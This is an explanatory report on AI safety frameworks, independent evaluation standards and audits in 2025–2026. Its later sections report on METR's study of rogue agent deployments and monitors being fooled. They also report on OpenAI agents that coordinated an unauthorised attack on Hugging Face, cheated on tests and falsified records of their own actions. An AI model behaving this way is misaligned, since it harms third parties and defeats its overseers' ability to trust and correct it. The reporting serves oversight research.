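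Checking whether a company follows its framework requires access to the company, but outsiders can track changes to the text, and doing so gave the graders some of their most useful results. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that "would" had become "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI progress about twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification for the changes.

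### A campaigner as grader

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in the results of its index. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The index's indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

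The index also grades companies on how they respond to proposed AI laws. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored California's SB 53. The summer panel criticised OpenAI for opposing that bill. Not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute does not say which reviewers graded which domains.

In the institute's defence, outside reviewers, most of them professors, assign the grades. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence it gives them. The superintelligence statement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so it would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade if a reviewer weighted indicators equally.

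The choice of domains probably matters more. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade, and no company got more than a D+ for it in Summer 2026. If the institute dropped that domain, Anthropic's overall C+ would become a B-. People who think the danger of human extinction is remote will see its inclusion as a campaign group skewing the grades, while those who take the danger seriously may think a sixth is too little.

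### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to pause training, with an exception only for an extreme emergency. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception was broader. If another developer produced a dangerous model without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. SaferAI gave this version 50% for its commitment to halt, a score that only OpenAI, Meta and xAI matched.

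Version 3 came out in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues report that it removed the unilateral pause commitments. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's summer index say Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. The table compares the two versions using these two assessments.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
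| Pausing training | Anthropic pauses if required safeguards are missing | Anthropic considers a pause | Unilateral promise dropped |
| Competitors | Their conduct may justify weaker safeguards | Their conduct affects whether Anthropic pauses | Exception widened |
| Responsible officer | A named role oversees the policy | The role continues | Kept |
| Outside check of procedure | About once a year | Outside check continues | Kept |
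| Risk reports | Internal reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review | Added |

Karnofsky, an early promoter of such policies, published a long defence of the new version. Stelling and colleagues cite it for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. A company that has to stop after a bad test result has a strong reason to decide that the result isn't so bad. But a promise to pause is of little use unless it holds when pausing is against the company's interests.

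Anthropic was more open about the change than xAI or Google DeepMind had been about theirs. It posts marked-up comparisons of successive versions on its website, so readers can see when it weakens a commitment, though they can do little about it. By 8 July 2026 the framework had reached version 3.4.

One reviewer on the summer index panel thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended reversing it. The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause commitments. If every company's restraint depends on the others, no company has to hold back first. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

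Outside review has produced one public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under the 2023 policy, an early warning could lead directly to a pause. Without that rule, a reviewer's disagreement probably has less effect on what the company does.

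Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this by January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" that it could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal early, on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounties. The promise was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic judged the result itself, and doing some research is much easier for a company than stopping work on a model.

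### Why the grade went up

Anthropic's framework grade in the index rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the panel condemned the loss of the pause commitment. Reviewers praised the new framework's detail and the outside reviews of its risk reports. These additions could outweigh the lost commitment because each reviewer gives a single grade for the whole domain.

Under SaferAI's weights, a commitment to stop counts for only 3.25% of the total score. It makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total. If Anthropic's score for halting fell from 50% to zero and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop by 1.6 points, from about 34% to about 33%. Anthropic would fall just behind OpenAI but still have nearly twice the median score.

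METR built its 2023 proposal around the commitment to halt, but in an average over 65 criteria that commitment counts as only one good practice among many. The score on that criterion is therefore the one to use for judging whether a company will stop, rather than the total.

### A pause without a pledge

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was holding back its latest model for six weeks. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company wanted time to develop new protections, including against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

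Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused anyway, which is some evidence for its view that it can act responsibly without a fixed rule. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it can end the delay when it likes. The delay also covers less than the 2023 policy, which promised to pause training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more broadly for slowing down and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps alongside principles for legislation.

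### Whether grades change conduct

The two editions of the index allow a rough test of whether companies followed the Future of Life Institute's recommendations. The institute made recommendations to each company in December 2025, and the companies had about six months to act on them by the following summer.

| Company | Recommendation, Winter 2025 | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer the survey and improve risk assessments | Answered the survey and ran more evaluations |
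| Anthropic | Replace loosely defined thresholds with numbers | Received the same recommendation again |
| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | Received a similar recommendation; framework unchanged since April 2025 |
| xAI | Cover more risks and set measurable thresholds | Framework unchanged since August 2025; did not answer the survey |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Publish a safety framework | None had published one |

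Meta provides the strongest evidence that the index influences companies. It did what the Future of Life Institute asked, published a new version of its framework in April 2026, and received a higher grade. But Meta had also changed its leadership, which the institute connects with the company's change in attitude, and deadlines under European and American laws were approaching. Answering the survey also helps a company's grade directly, because survey participation is one of the indicators.

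Anthropic published its whistleblower policy between the two editions of the index, after telling the institute that it would. The index may have influenced the timing, but it was not the source of the idea, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework had already promised rules to protect staff who report violations.

There is hardly any sign that outside grading has affected the measures that would burden companies most, such as numerical thresholds. xAI's case even suggests that a company with poor grades may stop cooperating.

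Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation. The four works they cite are weak support for this, and none is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social record affects recruitment, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and the fourth, presumably included by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren.

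Wang and colleagues point to better evidence from an older index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. For a study of the 2018 edition, a researcher read internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. This suggests that a score works mainly by helping campaigners, so its effect on AI companies would depend on whether anyone with influence over them, such as a legislator or a large customer, uses it.

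SaferAI may have had more direct influence by helping to write G42's framework than by grading frameworks. G42 is the only one of the twelve companies with a dedicated management-level risk committee, and its promise of annual external audits scored 90%, the highest on that criterion. These are the kinds of commitment that score well on the grading criteria, but the study doesn't identify which passages SaferAI contributed.

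## December 2025 to summer 2026: evaluators write rules for their own work

A developer that invites an outside group to test a model can still decide how long the group has, what it sees and how much it may publish. The developer could therefore keep a promise of outside testing even if the test reveals little. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations. Two research papers went further in January 2026. One set out how much access to a model evaluators need, and the other proposed audits of entire companies.

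### Testing on the developer's terms

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and note that under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try familiar ways around the safeguards. They usually can't design a new test, build the software a model needs to work as an agent, or repeat a test that went wrong.

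Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The developer's full test records could help an evaluator tell whether a model's good behaviour is genuine, but an evaluator with only a few days has little time to read them.

Evaluators also usually can't examine the calculations behind a model's answers. They send it prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. The company often gives them little technical information, and they often can't verify it.

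Developers have a good deal of control over the results too. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, how to interpret the findings and which to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Both groups include people who evaluate AI systems for a living and would gain from better terms. But their account is consistent with SaferAI's finding that none of the twelve companies with frameworks had promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

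Poor conditions can make a model look more dangerous than it is, since evaluators have no time to recheck a doubtful result. Missing a danger is the more serious error, because the company may release the model and cite the evaluation in its favour. If the danger is discovered later, the evaluator's reputation probably suffers as well, so evaluators have their own reason to want minimum terms.

### The AI Evaluator Forum

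Besides Transluce, which chairs the forum, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven founding members, none of them an AI company: METR, SecureBio, RAND, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University.

Transluce's invitation to the public launch in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised a discussion of the difficulties of evaluating frontier systems and the release of a new standard. The speakers came from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND, AVERI and the University of Illinois. They included Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and the first-named author of AEF-1.

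### The conditions in AEF-1

*AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a document of about 19 pages, rules out organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the developer whose system is under test. It requires the evaluator to disclose other ties, such as part-ownership by one of that developer's competitors.

SecureBio follows AEF-1 in every assessment and charges for some of them, so accepting payment for a test does not by itself violate the standard.

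The access an evaluator needs under AEF-1 depends on what it is trying to find out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise the requirements in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* An evaluator must at least be able to ask the model its own questions freely, and ideally it can also examine the model's internal workings. It needs enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough.

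AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators get relevant background information, including the standing instructions the company gives the model, facts about the model's training, the company's own test results and any known weaknesses. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

The evaluator must also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. SecureBio's rule that developers may not remove unfavourable results is one way to meet this condition.

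On transparency, SecureBio names the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, and which model versions it could access and when. If it had too little access, it explains how that probably affected its judgement. It withholds details that could help someone make a biological weapon, and tells readers whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions. SecureBio describes its own practice alongside the standard, so some of these details may go beyond what AEF-1 requires.

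The evaluator completes a checklist about each evaluation. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. The answers let readers compare evaluations without searching each report. But the evaluator is reporting on itself, and the wording of the questions determines what it has to reveal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment question misses recent jobs and pending offers, among other loopholes.

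SecureBio has also added rules to keep developers from training their models on its test. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on tasks that other people have seen. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have learned the answers in advance. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks the model failed and train it on those.

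### Independence from one test to the next

A completed checklist covers a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access to do the work. They argue that real independence requires freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so.

They studied twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings between 2022 and 2025. Some of the African researchers fully controlled the design of an evaluation but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models. None of these researchers achieved more than partial independence.

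Adan and colleagues found a similar division of labour when government institutes from several countries tested models together. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and ran the models. The published record contains no case in which Kenya ran them, though this doesn't prove that it couldn't.

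The same argument applies to evaluators with much greater resources. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. METR, for example, has received model access and free use from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It could meet every condition of AEF-1 in one project and still have reason to worry about access for the next.

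The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Governments have also been preparing their own guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, issued a best practice document in which it called third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of AI.

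Evidence that AEF-1 has spread beyond the organisations that wrote it is harder to find. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, gives three examples of early adoption: a Transluce evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles. All three organisations are founding members of the forum.

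### How much access is enough

AEF-1 calls for "sufficient" access and the EU code for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues thought neither text made clear what kind of access evaluators need and when, so they divided access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how much time they have.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and change the model's internal states while it runs. Charnock and colleagues combined these types of access with different amounts of information to form three access levels, which they matched to the three standards in the EU code.

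| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it can conclude | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards; basic information; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each answer, safety filter responses and a detailed account of the company's tests | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack | "The state of the art" |
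| AL3 | Also white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Whether the model is likely to have hidden abilities, and whether the company's reported results are accurate | "More innovative" |

Seeing a model's probabilities, as AL2 allows, can make a large difference to a test. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token is chosen at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question in a single token and picks a dangerous option once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator with only black-box access has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. After *n* attempts, the chance of never having seen the dangerous answer is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which is 37% for 1,000 attempts and 5% for 3,000. An evaluator who can see the probabilities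 would read off 0.1% after asking once.

If a model gives the dangerous answer with probability *p*, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million users asking the same question would get that answer about 1,000 times, so an answer that takes many attempts to find in testing can still matter after release. The shortcut works less well for long answers, such as laboratory instructions, because the model can express the same dangerous content in so many ways.

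Fine-tuning helps evaluators determine whether a model that refuses to answer lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. Further training on suitable examples can often bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model in 2023.

Deeper access has risks for the developer. An evaluator can use the probabilities to infer details of a model's design, and a version without safeguards would be useful to a criminal. Staff who work with several developers might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, using accounts that expire automatically, and showing sensitive documents only on site.

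More elaborate protection is still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have so far used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Giving evaluators more time also has drawbacks, because a developer may have to delay a release or let them start on an earlier version. If they start early, the model can change during the 20 days, and they may test something rather different from what customers receive.

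Parts of AL2 already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the British and American government institutes examine several versions of their safety filters and details of how they work. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is feasible for frontier companies, but they found no evidence that any company had given an outside evaluator more than 20 business days, or white-box access to a model whose weights were private.

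The match with the EU code is their interpretation, and they accept that others may read the code differently. Calling AL1 "best practice" is generous to the companies, and an evaluation of less than a week doesn't reach even that level.

The EU may secure deeper access for its own evaluations, using legal powers that private evaluators lack. The AI Act refers to access through a model's ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft rule would clarify that this covers the model's weights, the systems that run it and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The institute welcomed the draft partly because it could prevent long legal battles over what the Commission may see.

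### From testing a model to auditing a company

An evaluator can test a model properly and still give people the wrong idea about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by 48 authors led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, bases much of its argument on this problem. A company might submit its well-protected public model for testing while its staff use a more dangerous version. It might loosen a safety filter after the test, or protect its public service well but leave the servers that hold the weights exposed. Two models that are safe separately could also become dangerous when someone connects them to other tools.

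Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors would check the company's safety claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues also defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Assurance level | Typical duration | What the auditor must see | Example of a conclusion | What it could still miss |
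|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information and written statements from the company | The auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also safety documents, decision records, records of computing use, some model internals and staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
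| AAL-3 | Several years | Also full access to all models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and the hardware, with surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

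An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor collects enough evidence to judge whether a company followed its own safety framework when it released a model.

The AALs and the access levels are not interchangeable, because an evaluator could have white-box access to a model and learn nothing about the company's decisions. The lowest levels also differ in detail. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 comes from a three-week evaluation, or about 15 business days, which is shorter than the 20 days at AL1. But AAL-1 includes access to the raw scores behind the model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues do not include until AL2 or AL3.

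Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which they suggested might be those that had come within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

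They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they described their estimates as very uncertain. Higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer could easily afford this, but a non-profit that refuses company money would have to raise it from donors for every company it audits.

The proposal also ties stricter independence rules to higher levels. AAL-1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors would need income from several sources and a waiting period when moving between audit work and the industry. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. This is a sensible way to keep basic audits affordable, but it applies the lightest rules where auditors rely most on the company's word and a friendly auditor would have the most room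 to overlook something.

Companies would have a chance to correct factual errors and fix problems before publication. The full report would go to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Fixing a weakness before announcing it is sensible, since an early announcement could help attackers. But unless the summary describes the original problem, readers might not learn how bad things were before the audit.

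Some of the authors worked for organisations that could do these audits or supply related services, and others came from universities and policy institutes. They included staff from METR, Transluce and SaferAI, and did not necessarily agree with every claim. Their case for more auditing deserves some caution because some of them could benefit from it, as a company could from its case for testing itself. However, the problems they describe with testing one model at a time don't depend on who does the audits.

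### Who picks the evaluator and who publishes

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, had already issued its own guidance in an August 2025 report on how its member companies use third-party assessments. Internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. An outside assessor can confirm the results, apply an independent method or supply expertise the company lacks.

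The Frontier Model Forum's report recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", as a supplement to the company's own work, whereas AEF-1 describes what an outside evaluation needs to stand by itself. A company that already has the expertise might reasonably conclude from the Forum's report that it doesn't need an outsider, but under AEF-1 that expertise would not make the company's own test independent.

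The developer usually picks the evaluator. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to one or commissions and pays for one. AEF-1 is compatible with both arrangements, so a developer could choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues wanted standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

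Under its own rules, SecureBio publishes a separate report or statement alongside the developer's when the results are suitable for release, so that the developer can't take its findings out of context. The developer doesn't have to agree with SecureBio's conclusions, but it still decides whether to invite SecureBio again.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026, with a completed AEF-1 checklist. The report examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR non-public information, including details of how their staff used these models.

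METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides this question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR judged ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, at acting without being noticed and at predicting what an opponent would do, all of which matter for staying hidden.

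METR studied how agents behave by collecting incidents from published reports, its own tests and what the companies told it privately. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

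METR also concluded that monitoring was likely to work because the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks. The evidence included technical information about how the models were built and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look readable. The statements are much harder for an outsider to check. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of them.

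METR found it plausible that agents had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR told its supporters that the report was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That is METR's own judgment, but it certainly had much better access than in 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude from the outside. The project probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues. METR relied on some company statements, as an AAL-1 auditor would, but it also looked beyond a single product and examined safeguards from inside one of the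 companies.

Most safety evaluations take place when a company is about to release a model, by which time its own staff may have been using the model for months. For this report, METR instead assessed the companies over a set period, and it thinks this could become a regular exercise. This timing suits the danger because an agent could start a rogue deployment inside a company before the public had heard of the model.

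### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviewed risk assessments that companies had written themselves. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. In a review like this, the reviewer starts from the company's argument and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This costs less than a new investigation, but the reviewer can easily miss a danger that the company left out.

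METR disagreed with Anthropic over an early warning threshold in a later review, which covered the report on the July models. METR published its opinion separately, so readers could see where it differed from Anthropic's. The disagreement is some evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on for access, although this was a fairly mild test because METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion.

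## Autumn 2026: a White House accord and evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and coordinated the attack over several days. OpenAI let METR study their behaviour. Less than five weeks after METR published its findings, six companies promised the White House to work with outside evaluators. By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees.

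### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

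OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. The attackers seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. Some also ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the group.

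The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a problem because the transcripts were a main source of evidence. A small share of the agents' communication was also missing from the data. Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR described as often unreliable. The broad account is probably sound because it rests on a very large number of messages, but the exact counts are estimates.

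OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

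METR admitted in a footnote that another pressure had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR stood by its conclusions, but the admission shows that an evaluator can have a reason to be gentle with a company even when it refuses the company's money.

### Why the incident raised demand for outside checks

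On 28 July, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted the researchers to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents had deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted the researchers to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months.

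The August investigation answered many questions about what the agents did. It could not assess OpenAI's remedies, which were out of scope, or trace the behaviour back through the earlier training incidents. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

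Some important information about OpenAI's conduct came from the press. On 29 September The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Internal emails showed executives calling for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. METR's investigators might have learned this if they had been free to examine how OpenAI made decisions, but their questions were about the agents.

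KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September three state legislators, including Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 53, called for an industry-wide agreement. They described the agents' behaviour as a "warning shot". On 30 September Chris Painter, METR's president, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the attack and similar patterns across the industry.

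### Amodei's proposal

In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the company.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who, unlike ordinary outside testers, would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the staff involved. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, look for risks it had missed, and report incidents.

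An embedded evaluator could catch things that tests of a finished model miss, such as a warning that staff raised two months before release and the company ignored.

American bank regulators already do something similar. They station examiners in the largest banks to read internal records and question staff throughout the year. These examiners have a legal right to be there, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas an AI company's embedded evaluators are there by invitation. The evaluators do have one advantage, which is that they may publish as much as their agreement with the company allows, while examiners' findings about individual banks are mostly confidential.

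The leaders of several competitors made similar calls. The AI Evaluator Forum cites statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, as well as Amodei's. None of them had yet settled what an evaluator could see or publish.

### What the evaluators asked for

The forum published its letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI, SaferAI and AVERI, and staff from METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, but several work for organisations that might supply the embedded evaluators, so they were partly asking for terms that would apply to their own work.

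They wanted embedded evaluators at all frontier companies, under at least five conditions.

The first was independence. No frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control. This is stricter on ownership than AEF-1, which rules out control only by the developer being tested.

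Companies should also host several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. If only one group has access, outsiders can't tell whether its judgements are careful or odd.

The third condition was transparency. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their work. The company could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board.

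Fourth, companies should not retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. The signatories asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue even if the findings were unfavorable.

Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including access to systems, data, tools and offices. They should be able to speak to staff one to one. The signatories allowed exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

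The signatories did not think embedding evaluators inside companies would be enough. They also wanted companies to keep expanding public transparency and to give a wider range of independent researchers access to their models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had backed embedding evaluators. The accord had no dates attached when the companies signed it. In early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

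| Commitment | Purpose, as reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety teams | Give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or misusing technical systems | 31 December 2026 |
| Evaluation partnerships | Have outside organisations assess the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended | 31 January 2027 |
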